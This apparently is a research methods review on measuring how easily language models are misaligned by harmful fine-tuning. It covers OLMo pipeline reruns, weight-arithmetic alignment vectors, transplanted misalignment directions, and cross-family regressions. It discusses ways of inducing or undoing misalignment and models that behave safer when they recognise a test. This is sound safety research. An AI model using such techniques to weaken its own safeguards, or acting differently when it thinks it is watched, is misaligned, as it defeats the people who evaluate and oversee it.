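A researcher who attacks released checkpoints controls the attack but not the post-training, so they can't, for instance, change the order of the stages. Preference optimization always follows supervised fine-tuning in Ai2's main pipelines, so its effect depends on what the earlier stage left behind. Preference optimization removed 23% of the base model's variety in OLMo 3 Instruct but only 4% in Think, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to supervised fine-tuning having left little variety in Think to remove. Similarly, a stage might add nothing to susceptibility only because an earlier stage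 had already raised it. Apertus puts reinforcement learning before preference optimization, but its developer, data and base model also differ from OLMo's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

Each stage also changes the model's capabilities. The OLMo 3 base model solved 56% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. If a model becomes much easier to misalign after supervised fine-tuning, the cause could be the safety examples, the mathematics examples, or learning to answer in a chat format.

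A stage's effect also depends on its data. A finding that preference optimization raised the unsafe rate applies only to the preference pairs Ai2 used, and a different set could have lowered the rate.

Later stages can also affect the measurement. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two 32B Think models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The model with more training mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. The paper cites earlier work showing that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. An apparent drop in susceptibility after reinforcement learning could therefore come from the model recognising the test, so it is worth counting how often each attacked copy mentions being tested.

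### Rerunning the pipeline with a part removed

Because the data and code are public, a researcher can repeat the training and change one part of it:

1. Rerun the original recipe unchanged, and check that the result matches the released checkpoint on benchmarks and safety tests.
2. Rerun it with one change, either leaving out a whole stage or replacing one stage's safety examples with other examples from the same stage.
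3. Run the later stages with their original data.
4. Repeat each version with several random seeds.
5. Attack every version in the same way, and compare it with the unchanged rerun instead of the released model.

Leaving out a whole stage shows its total effect, including any change in capability. Replacing only the safety examples comes closer to measuring the effect of alignment training alone. They make up only about 5% of the OLMo 3 supervised data that Tice and colleagues used, so replacing them should change capability very little.

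Rerunning training stages is practical at 7 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues reran every stage of the recipe except reinforcement learning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reran supervised fine-tuning from the base model on only the Instruct data, because the released checkpoint had also trained on reasoning data. On three benchmarks, the new model scored within about 2 points of what Ai2 reported for its own unreleased version without reasoning data. Researchers can also rerun part of a stage. The Hugging Face group cbai-eval-awareness, in *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, repeated the first 100 steps of the 32B model's reasoning stage with the data in its original order and saved the model every 25 steps.

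Goodfire's study is the best example of changing one stage's data. The researchers used OLMo 2's internal activity to find the preference pairs most likely to have taught it to comply with harmful requests. They then repeated preference optimization from the SFT checkpoint with modified data, and compared each result with a rerun on the unmodified data.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Drop in harmful answers |
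|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the most suspect pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the twenty models that wrote the answers | 84% |

This shows that the preference data caused most of the harmful behaviour, which the released checkpoints alone could not have shown. Removing the pairs didn't reduce scores on mathematics, instruction-following or a test of needless refusals, but swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Goodfire didn't fine-tune the repaired models on harmful data. Doing so would be a useful test of susceptibility, because the models have the same size and starting checkpoint and similar ability but differ in alignment.

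Rerunning the pipeline with the safety examples removed from one stage can be misleading, because another stage can make up for the change. If the supervised data loses its safety examples but the preference data still teaches refusal, the final model may be as susceptible to misalignment as before, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that safety training has no effect. Removing the safety examples from each stage separately and from both together shows whether this has happened.

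### A plan of runs

The medical advice data from Askin and colleagues is a good fit for the attack. It has 4,100 training prompts, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned one, so the benign control differs from the attack only in the answers. It also avoids the problem of base models replying to everything in code. However, the aligned answers may act as some alignment training, because Askin and colleagues found that aligned data on almost any of their subjects restored misaligned models to near-normal behaviour. The base checkpoint would benefit most from this, so its benign copy may end up better behaved than the original, which would inflate its excess. Reporting the change from the original as well would reveal this.

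The plan has three parts:

- **Released 7B checkpoints.** These are the base, the three Think and three Instruct checkpoints, and the instruction-following and general RL-Zero models, which differed most in unsafe answers.
- **Released 32B Instruct checkpoints.** The base and the checkpoints after each of the three stages show whether the stage effects carry over to a larger model.
- **Reruns at 7B.** Supervised fine-tuning starts from the base and uses the Instruct data, with and without its safety examples, three times each. Each of the six resulting models then goes through preference optimization twice, with and without the safety pairs. That makes 18 new models, and the six that stop after supervised fine-tuning also show the effect of leaving out preference optimization.

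| Part | Models to attack | Datasets | Repeats | Attack runs | New training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released 7B | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Released 32B Instruct | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Reruns at 7B | 18 | 2 | 2 | 72 | 18 |
| Total | 31 | | | 202 | 18 |

Including the 31 models that have not been attacked, the researcher has 233 models to test. If the standard deviation between repeated runs is again 5 points, five repeats give each stage effect a margin of error of about 9 points. Ten repeats would reduce the margin to about 6 points but add 130 attack runs.

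The reruns use nearly all the compute. Six rounds of supervised fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples process about 16 times as many examples as all 202 attack runs together, if each makes one pass through its data. A researcher without enough compute for that could start from the released Instruct-SFT checkpoint and rerun only preference optimization, with and without its safety pairs, three times each. Including the attacks on the released 7B checkpoints, this takes 6 training runs and 114 attack runs, but it doesn't test the effect of the safety examples in the supervised data.

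## Changing the strength of alignment by weight arithmetic

Weight arithmetic can produce models with a range of alignment strengths from only two trained copies. The researcher subtracts one copy's weights from the other's, then adds different amounts of the difference to one of the copies to make as many versions as the experiment needs.

### The alignment vector

Let θ(unaligned) stand for all the weights of a model with little safety training, and θ(aligned) for the weights of the same model after safety training. The alignment vector is

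v = θ(aligned) − θ(unaligned)

and it produces a family of models, one for each value of the number λ:

θ(λ) = θ(unaligned) + λv

Suppose one weight is 0.20 in the unaligned model and 0.26 in the aligned one, so that v is 0.06 at that position. When λ is 0.5, the weight is 0.23, which applies half of the change that safety training made. This is interpolation. When λ is 1.5, the weight is 0.29, which applies 1.5 times the change. This is extrapolation. When λ is −0.5, the weight is 0.17, which moves the model away from alignment and may make it behave worse than the unaligned model or may only damage it.

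Like separately trained copies, the models in the family are the same size but differ in alignment. Making a model for a new value of λ takes only an addition and some storage, although the researcher still has to test and attack every model.

### The procedure

1. Take a checkpoint that follows instructions but has had little safety training, and make two copies. Train both on the same harmless examples for the same number of steps, but give one copy safety examples where the other gets filler.
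2. Subtract the weights to get v, and build θ(λ) for at least five values of λ.
3. Measure every model's starting alignment, and its capability on several benchmarks.
4. Keep the values of λ at which every benchmark score stays within a margin chosen beforehand.
5. Fine-tune each remaining model on the same harmful data and on a matched benign control, and compute the drift and the excess.
6. Plot the excess against the measured starting alignment, because equal steps in λ needn't produce equal steps in behaviour.

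It also helps to build a control vector from two copies trained on filler with different random seeds, and to scale it to the length of v. If adding this vector also changes susceptibility, then moving the weights affects susceptibility regardless of direction. Because every model in the series depends on the same v, testing five values of λ still tests only one safety-training run. Repeating the experiment with a new pair of copies shows how much the result depends on that run.

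In this invented sweep, capability is an average benchmark score, and starting alignment is the share of good answers on an alignment test before the attack. The margin for capability is 2 points above or below the score at λ = 0.

| λ | Capability | Starting alignment | Excess misalignment | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 52% | 38% | 9 points | No, 8 points less capable |
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 18 points | Yes |
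| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 15 points | Yes |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 12 points | Yes |
| 1.5 | 53% | 94% | 5 points | No, 7 points less capable |

Across the three usable points, starting alignment rises by 40 points and the excess falls by 6, or 0.15 points of excess per point of alignment. Fitting a straight line that also includes λ = 1.5 gives 0.24, but that model may have resisted the attack partly because it was too damaged to learn much from it. Adding λ = −0.5 as well lowers the estimate to 0.08, since that model is also damaged and is the least aligned. Testing more values within the usable range, such as 0.25 and 0.75, would be better than extending the range.

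### Vectors that grade behaviour

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, tested whether changing λ gradually changes a model's safety. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, took the resulting change in weights as the vector, and measured how often the model at each λ gave the safe answer in a pair the higher probability. The rate rose from 53% at λ = 0, close to chance, to 93% at λ = 1. Below 0 the scores were inconsistent, and even large negative values didn't make the model fully unsafe.

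A vector for a different trait did reverse at negative λ. Shahriar and colleagues trained the same model to give expert medical answers. It preferred the expert answer 95% of the time at λ = 0.5, and preferred to avoid the question 84% of the time at λ = −1.2. The effect of a negative λ therefore depends on the trait, and for safety it seems unwise to rely on negative values to produce misaligned models.

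*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) comes closer to the procedure above, because its vector runs from an instruction-tuned model to a safety-tuned one. The paper reports that multiplying this vector by more than 1 could make the safety-tuned models safer still. With a weak form of safety training, this made the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) while preserving its performance on harmless requests.

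### LoX: exaggerating the main safety directions

Neither experiment attacked the models with harmful data. Perin and colleagues did, using the defence they call LoX, for low-rank extrapolation. They start from the change that alignment made to each weight matrix, ΔW, and split it into simple components ordered by size. They then look for the smallest number of components, k, that makes the base model refuse as reliably as the aligned one. This took six components in one of their models and three in the others. LoX adds an extra helping of those components:

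W(LoX) = W(base) + ΔW + α × (the k largest components of ΔW)

They usually set α to 1.25. In the family above, this makes λ 2.25 along the few main directions and leaves it at 1 along the rest.

The table gives the share of dangerous requests that got a harmful answer after three kinds of fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it.

| Model | Alignment examples | School mathematics | General instructions | Identity shifting |
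|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |

LoX lowered the rate in eleven of the twelve cases, though several of the drops for Mistral are too small to distinguish from noise with 100 requests. For the Llama model with more alignment data, it also cut the rate from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. The exception was the identity-shifting attack on the Llama model with less alignment data, where the rate was 12 points higher with LoX. Each of the two averages compared there comes from three runs, so the difference has a margin of error of about 18 points and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that LoX helped.

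These gains suggest that stronger alignment protects refusals, the opposite of what the alignment explanation predicts. But LoX also reduced the models' capability. Before any attack, the helpfulness of the better-aligned Llama model fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and that of the other Llama model fell from 1.36 to 1.18. With α at 1.5, the answers became nonsense, and Perin and colleagues had to lower α to 0.5 for one of the Mistral models to avoid the same result. A strict capability margin would probably exclude most of these models.

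But the extrapolated models could still learn from new data, so lost ability probably doesn't explain the whole gain. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the better-aligned Llama model solved 36.5% of the problems with LoX and 37.1% without it. After fine-tuning on another set of general instructions, it was slightly more helpful with LoX (2.23 against 2.07), and it gave harmful answers 7% of the time with LoX and 52% without it.

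The protection didn't grow steadily with λ. Perin and colleagues ran the identity-shifting attack on the better-aligned Llama model at several strengths, exaggerating the top 6 components, the top 100 or all of them. The last column, where all components are exaggerated, is the family θ(λ) itself.

| λ along the exaggerated directions | Top 6 | Top 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extrapolation) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
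| 1.5 | 98% | 77% | 51% |
| 1.75 | 94% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 47% | 7% | 85% |
| 2.25 | 42% | 38% | Not attacked |

Extrapolating from λ = 1 to λ = 1.5 appears to help if it covers every component and hurt if it covers six. Extrapolating to λ = 2 appears to do the reverse. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some of these differences are much larger than the spread between runs. A sweep therefore needs several values of λ, because the effect may not be linear.

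### Whether capability stays fixed

The design works only if capability stays flat across the usable range, and whether it does can depend on the benchmark. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, measured general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) at five values of λ. Their results are only indirect evidence about safety vectors in weight space, because they blended the outputs of an aligned and an unaligned path through the same model and aligned it on general preference data.

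| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4% | 82.2% | 59.8% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 77.8% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 72.7% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
| 1.5 | 70.0% | 69.0% | 60.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 54.7% |

Qwen's mathematics score fell by more than 4 points at λ = 0.5 and by almost 10 at λ = 1, before any extrapolation, although nearly the whole range of λ looks usable for both models if judged by general knowledge alone. In conversation, the quality of Qwen's first replies kept rising with λ, but the quality of its second replies fell from 7.5 out of 10 at λ = 0.5 to 5.6 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues think the second replies got worse because the preference data contained only single-turn conversations.

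The usable range can also be very narrow. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes interpolation between ordinary models and versions trained to resist disturbances to their internal state. The largest λ that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 5 points of the original ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across six Llama and Qwen models. At 0.1, the model receives only a tenth of the change, which may be too little to produce a measurable difference in susceptibility.

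### What else the vector carries

Many developers release both a base and a chat checkpoint, and subtracting the base weights from the chat weights gives a vector without any further training. That vector contains everything post-training changed, including instruction-following, so testing models at several points along it gives a finer-grained comparison of the base and chat checkpoints but has the same confounders.

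Splitting the vector into components doesn't reliably isolate the safety part. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the largest components of the alignment change in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those components. This made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping an equally large part of the update along random directions. Results were similar when they built the vector from training on safe answers alone. These look like directions in which a model is generally easy to change, and changes along them affect more than safety.

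This casts doubt on LoX's premise that the largest components carry safety. It doesn't contradict the measured gains, but it offers another explanation for the ability lost with LoX. It also leaves open whether a cleaner vector exists, because Ponkshe and colleagues did their safe-answer training on base models, which were presumably learning to answer at the same time. Starting both copies from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, as in the procedure above, should remove most of this confound.

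A vector built for one narrow domain can also change a model's behavior in others. At λ = 0.5, the medical vector that Shahriar and colleagues built raised the model's preference for expert answers on financial questions from 81% to 100%. At λ = −1.2, it made the model prefer to avoid legal and financial questions roughly three quarters of the time. Safety stayed at 57% to 58%, but helpfulness went from 66% to 49%. Researchers therefore have to check traits related to the one the vector was meant to change.

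Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, cancel some of the unwanted content by fine-tuning one small copy towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one weight change from the other. This largely removes whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the examples. They used the resulting vectors to reduce flattery and to induce misalignment. Editing weights often gave stronger control over behaviour on unfamiliar questions, before general ability suffered, than editing activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs).

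A vector may also have a different effect when added to another checkpoint. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) adds the difference between a general chat model and its base to models specialised in particular subjects. This made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 about as safe as the chat model and made a Qwen coding model safer, with little loss of expertise in any of the three. But it made a Qwen mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. For a test of susceptibility, the safest choice is to add v only to the checkpoint it came from.

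### Models that no training produced

The model at λ = 0.5 is made by averaging weights, and ordinary training on half the safety data might have produced a very different model. This may be less of a concern for closely related models. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that models given different kinds of safety fine-tuning were linearly connected, meaning that the models along the straight line between them also worked well. A base model and its chat version are usually further apart, so this result may not apply to them.

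The researcher can check whether interpolated models behave like trained ones by training one extra copy on half the safety examples and attacking both it and θ(0.5). If the two have similar capability, starting alignment and excess misalignment, the interpolated series is probably a fair substitute for trained copies. If they differ, the sweep still describes those particular weights, but it is weak evidence about what a developer would get by doing less safety training.

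Behaviour may also change abruptly. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the weights of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B in 20 steps and tested each resulting model on 80 harmful requests. Models near the chat end were as safe as the chat model. The team also shifted the weights of four chat models in random directions. Each model kept refusing up to a certain distance and then suddenly lost its safety, while its ability declined gradually from the start. They call the region where a model stays safe a safety basin.

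If the same holds along v, a sweep could contain several models with identical starting alignment and then one that complies with almost everything, with nothing in between. Spacing λ more closely around the jump would help fill this gap. The models with identical starting alignment are also useful, because they refuse equally often but lie at different distances from the edge of the basin. Peng and colleagues found that a model stays safe when fine-tuning leaves it inside the basin. Attacking several of these models would therefore show whether extra alignment that doesn't affect refusal rates still makes a model harder to corrupt.

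Their experiment also shows that it is easy to mismeasure refusals at low values of λ. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. When given the chat format, the base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and this counted as a refusal. In this range, a judge that reads the answers is more reliable than a list of phrases.

### Transplanting a misalignment direction

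Arithmetic can also add misalignment to a model that never had harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, did this with activations rather than weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code until it gave some broadly misaligned answers, then subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. They added the resulting direction at one late layer of a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first.

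The recipient gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 2.83% of the time, averaged over three training seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. In a larger test with 2,000 answers per condition, the base model gave misaligned answers 3.55% of the time with the misalignment direction added, 0.90% with a random direction and 0.55% with nothing added. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. The effect is small, and the three-seed average covers only seeds whose source became misaligned enough to supply a direction. Drake and Eberstadt excluded a fourth seed because its source gave only one misaligned answer in 251.

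A base model could act on a misalignment direction taken from elsewhere, which is further evidence that misalignment doesn't depend on safety training. But the transplant tests whether a model can express the behaviour, not how easily it would learn it from harmful data. In one of the paper's own tests, on a 7-billion-parameter model, pushing the model along the direction during fine-tuning on code produced no more broad misalignment than pushing it in a random direction.

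It is less clear whether post-training makes a model resist the transplant. Drake and Eberstadt report in one place that adding the direction to a base model mostly made its answers incoherent, and in another that the base model did become misaligned while two instruction-tuned recipients resisted. If the instruction-tuned models do resist, post-training gives some protection, at least against this kind of intervention.

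Their measurements also raise a doubt about using base-to-chat vectors to study emergent misalignment. The misalignment direction was almost perpendicular to the direction from base to instruct activations, with an average cosine of about 0.04. In all four fine-tuned instruct models, a similar proportion of the total change was back towards the base, whether the code was secure or insecure. Only the model trained with LoRA on insecure code also moved along the misalignment direction, and only that model became broadly misaligned. Raising or lowering λ might therefore change how well refusals survive, as LoX did, but have much less effect on emergent misalignment.

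A single direction may not represent misalignment in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3.1 32B, removing a direction taken from the insecure-code model made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less so. Results for activations also may not apply to weights. Nadaf found that removing a set of misalignment directions from a model's activations eliminated the misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates during training did not. To combine the two methods, a researcher could add directions from several harmful datasets to every model in the λ series, separately fine-tune the same models on those datasets, and check whether the effect of adding the directions predicts which models become most misaligned after fine-tuning.

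## Regressing susceptibility on capability across model families

A regression across families uses models already released by several developers. The researcher gives each model the same harmful fine-tuning, then estimates how susceptibility varies with capability among models that were equally well aligned beforehand. This covers a much wider range of sizes than any one family offers and needs no new post-training. But the researcher doesn't control how the models were made, so the estimate depends on which differences between them the regression can adjust for.

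### The equation

For model i in family j, the usual form is

S_ij = α + β C_ij + γ A_ij + u_j + e_ij

| Term | What it is | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| S_ij | Excess misalignment over the benign control | Nothing, since this is the outcome |
| α | A constant | The general level of susceptibility |
| β C_ij | Capability, such as an average of several benchmarks | Faster learning and anything else that rises with capability, including alignment training that A fails to register |
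| γ A_ij | Alignment score before the attack | Differences in behaviour that the alignment test can detect |
| u_j | A constant for each family | Whatever the family shares, such as pretraining data, tokenizer, architecture and general post-training recipe |
| e_ij | The remainder | Chance in the training run, judge noise, and oddities of one model, such as layers that the attack missed |

A positive β favours the capability explanation, and a positive γ favours the alignment explanation. Both estimates are reliable only if the scores measure capability and alignment training well. For example, models that refuse every test question get the same A regardless of how much safety data they were trained on, so any effect of the extra data shows up in β, u or e instead of γ.

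Because alignment training may be a mediator, it is worth fitting the equation without A as well, to estimate the total effect of capability.

The regression can give each family its own free constant or assume that the constants come from one normal distribution. With free constants, only comparisons within a family affect β and γ, so a family with a single model contributes nothing to either. The second option also uses the differences between families, but it requires a family's constant to be unrelated to its models' capability. That is hard to believe, because the developers with the most capable models probably also spend the most on safety.

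A compromise is to split capability into the family's average, C̄_j, and each model's distance from that average, and to give each part its own slope:

S_ij = α + β_W (C_ij − C̄_j) + β_B C̄_j + γ A_ij + u_j + e_ij

β_W is the slope within families and β_B is the slope across them. Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) estimates the correlation between two grammatical features separately for language families and for individual languages. The model with a family component fitted the data overwhelmingly better than one that treated every language as independent.

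### Why models of one family are not independent observations

Models from the same family resemble each other in ways that benchmark scores don't capture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different developers, so separate families aren't entirely independent either. The study measured factual mistakes rather than responses to harmful fine-tuning, but the shared data and methods that produce those mistakes could easily affect susceptibility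 too.

The effective number of independent models depends on how much of the variation in susceptibility lies between families. Suppose half of it does, and a study has four families of three models each. In the worst case, where capability differs only between families, the twelve models provide as much information as 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6 independent ones. A correlation of 0.67 across six independent models has a 95% confidence interval of −0.31 to 0.96.

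*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a more basic version of this mistake, in which researchers count each answer as a separate participant. A million answers from 12 models are still a sample of only 12 models. The paper suggests using about 20 or more models for a regression with nested levels. With only a few, it recommends describing the results for those models without generalizing to others.

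Parameter count, release date and alignment effort also tend to be correlated. A developer with more money can train a larger model and will probably have a larger safety team. Newer models benefit from better methods for both capability and safety. When two predictors correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each of their slopes is 1 / √(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The regression still estimates a slope for each, but adding or removing a few models can shift much of the estimated effect from one predictor to the other.

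The same confounding occurs in other research areas. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares activity in language models with brain scans, pooling models from several families. Because pooling confounds size with pretraining data, tokenizer and architecture, the paper repeats the analysis within two families. The correlation with size was 0.90 for five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 for six Qwen2.5 models, although the Qwen figure depends heavily on the two largest. These within-family trends are better evidence than a pooled correlation would have been.

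### An invented case where the slopes have opposite signs

Suppose three developers have each released three models. The numbers are invented.

| Developer | Released | Starting alignment | Capability scores | Excess misalignment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 60% | 40, 50, 60 | 20, 22, 24 |
| B | 2025 | 75% | 55, 65, 75 | 13, 15, 17 |
| C | 2026 | 90% | 70, 80, 90 | 6, 8, 10 |

Within every family, misalignment rises by 2 points for every 10 points of capability. Across the family averages, it falls by 4.7 points for every 10 points of capability. A single line through all nine models gives a fall of 2.6 points, with a correlation of −0.65. Every developer's largest model is the easiest of its models to misalign, but a researcher who ignored families would conclude that more capable models are harder to misalign.

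When starting alignment is added to the equation without family constants, the slope for capability becomes +0.2, which matches the slope inside the families, and each point of starting alignment is associated with 0.67 fewer points of misalignment. This doesn't show that starting alignment explains the differences between families, because release year fits the data exactly as well, with each year associated with 10 fewer points. Any other variable that puts the developers in the order A, B, C at even intervals would also fit as well, such as the share of harmful text that each one filtered out of its pretraining data. With family constants included, γ, the coefficient on starting alignment, can't be estimated because starting alignment doesn't vary inside any family.

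For questions about alignment, this study has three observations, not nine. It can estimate the capability slope within families reasonably well, but that slope includes any difference in how deeply safety training affected each model size.

### Size and misalignment in 13 models

In the best-known regression of this kind, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code and found a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012) between model size and excess misalignment. With 13 models, the approximate 95% interval is 0.19 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to very strong. The result doesn't depend much on the scoring, since the correlation had an absolute value of 0.76 when they used the share of misaligned answers instead of the average score.

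Correlating the paper's per-model results with parameter count gives about 0.79, not the published 0.67. Using the logarithm of parameter count gives 0.75. The reason for the gap isn't clear, but the correlation is positive in every case.

Size is uncertain for some of the models. Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. For mixture-of-experts models they counted every parameter, and counting only the parameters each token uses would change the models' order by size.

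A bigger concern is how few models produce the trend. Four of the 13 have at least 200 billion parameters, including the three with the largest excess. Among the other nine, which range from 4 to 120 billion, the correlation is about 0.32, with an interval of −0.44 to 0.81. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two most affected models, or differences between families, could be driving the result. If there is a minimum size for emergent misalignment, as they suspect, a straight line is the wrong shape for the data, and its slope doesn't describe models on either side of that size.

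Much of the relationship between size and excess comes from comparisons between developers. Across all 13 models, excess rises by about 1.3 points on the ten-point scale for each tenfold increase in size (interval 0.5 to 2.1). With a separate constant for each of the four open families and for GPT-4o, the slope falls to about 0.7 (interval −0.3 to 1.7). DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which account for the three largest effects in the study, do not contribute to this estimate because each appears at only one size. The slope is positive within each of the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, which favors the capability explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the pooled correlation suggests.

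The correlation was stronger after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, at 0.90 across the 12 open models (interval 0.67 to 0.97). Size also correlated with the loss of truthfulness, at 0.72. These results make it less likely that the code result was a fluke, but both come from the same 12 models, so anything peculiar to DeepSeek would affect both. Part of the 0.90 may also come from larger models learning the advice more thoroughly, because the medical data overlaps with the test questions.

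### Starting alignment and the size of the fall

Schreiber and Goldstein also found a correlation of −0.60 (p = 0.002) between a model's starting alignment and the fall in its score, and controlling for size didn't change it. They conclude that size and starting alignment are separate predictors of susceptibility. But their correlation with size uses the excess over the benign control, which starting alignment barely predicted (r = −0.15, p = 0.50).

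The starting-alignment correlations also seem to count each training run separately, because their p-values are consistent with about 23 observations, the number of model and random seed combinations in the study. Two runs of one model share a starting point, so they aren't independent tests of whether starting alignment matters. If the effective sample size is 12, the p-value for the correlation of −0.60 rises to about 0.04, and its confidence interval widens from [−0.81, −0.25] to [−0.87, −0.04]. The interval for the correlation of −0.15 would be [−0.67, 0.46], which is too wide to show that starting alignment has no effect on the excess.

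A correlation between a starting score and the change from that score can appear even when nothing about the start affects the outcome. Let X be a model's starting score and Y its final score. Suppose the two are independent and have the same variance, σ². Then:

1. The change is Y − X, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ².
2. The covariance of X with the change is cov(X, Y) − var(X) = 0 − σ² = −σ².
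3. The correlation is −σ² / (σ × √2 σ) = −1/√2, or about −0.71.

The drop in score, X − Y, is calculated from the starting score X, so X is on both sides when the two are compared. Even if the final score Y is unrelated to X, models with a higher X fall further on average. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) calls this mathematical coupling. It describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work better for patients with very high pressure, a pattern that disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

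The correlation of −0.60 is closer to zero than the −0.71 that two unrelated sets of scores would give, and its interval includes −0.71 whether it is calculated from 12 observations or 23. Controlling for size doesn't remove the coupling, which comes from how the change is calculated.

This doesn't prove that the −0.60 is an artefact. A model's scores before and after fine-tuning are unlikely to be completely unrelated, and the value to expect from coupling alone depends on how closely they agree. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss the general case. If ρ is the correlation between the starting and final scores, and s is the spread of the final scores divided by the spread of the starting scores, then

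correlation of start with change = (sρ − 1) / √(1 + s² − 2sρ)

With equal spreads, the result is −0.71 when ρ is 0, −0.50 when ρ is 0.5 and −0.22 when ρ is 0.9. So −0.60 would be remarkable if the models had mostly kept their order and the spread hadn't changed, and unremarkable if the attack had scrambled them. Different combinations of s and ρ give the same −0.60:

| Spread of final scores compared with starting scores (s) | Correlation of starting and final scores (ρ) | What happened to the models |
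|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.28 | Better-aligned models stayed slightly ahead |
| A third wider | 0 | Starting alignment made no difference to where a model ended up |
| Twice as wide | −0.23 | Better-aligned models tended to end up worse |

Only the last row would support the idea that alignment training gives an attacker something to invert. The near-zero correlation with the excess counts against that idea. It isn't far-fetched, though, because a few models moved a long way while most barely moved, which could have widened the spread.

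A simpler way to separate these cases is to leave the change out and regress the final score on the starting score:

final = a + b × start

If b is 1, every model falls by the same amount on average, wherever it started. If b is 0, the attack removes the original differences. If b is negative, the models that started best end up worst. The slope of the change on the starting score is b − 1, so a negative correlation between the two shows only that b is below 1. The four models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on different text about AI look like a case of b near 0, since they started far apart and none ended consistently ahead.

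Noise in the starting score also pushes b towards 0. Measuring the starting score on a separate batch of answers keeps the same error from entering both sides of the regression, but Chiolero and colleagues point out that it makes any real relationship look weaker. They found that Blomqvist's correction worked better in simulations. If k is the share of the variance in starting scores that is measurement noise, the corrected slope for the change is (slope + k) / (1 − k). With k = 0.2, a slope of −0.5 becomes −0.375. The researcher can estimate k by running the starting test twice on every model.

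Goldsmith and colleagues study stroke recovery, where researchers had argued for years over whether patients with worse initial impairment really recover more or only seem to because of coupling. They recommend checking the ratio of the variances of starting and final scores separately from the correlation between those scores. The relationship remained after these checks in several real datasets. They also warn that a scale with a maximum can create an artificial pattern, because patients near the top have little room to improve. Alignment scores have a maximum too, and many chat models start close to it.

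### EMERGE and the newest models

The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues gives a different result for model size. Using a rule fixed in advance, they chose the newest ordinary instruction-tuned model with 4 to 70 billion parameters from each of four open families that had already shown emergent misalignment (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral). They then added two older Qwen and two older Gemma models to widen the range of sizes.

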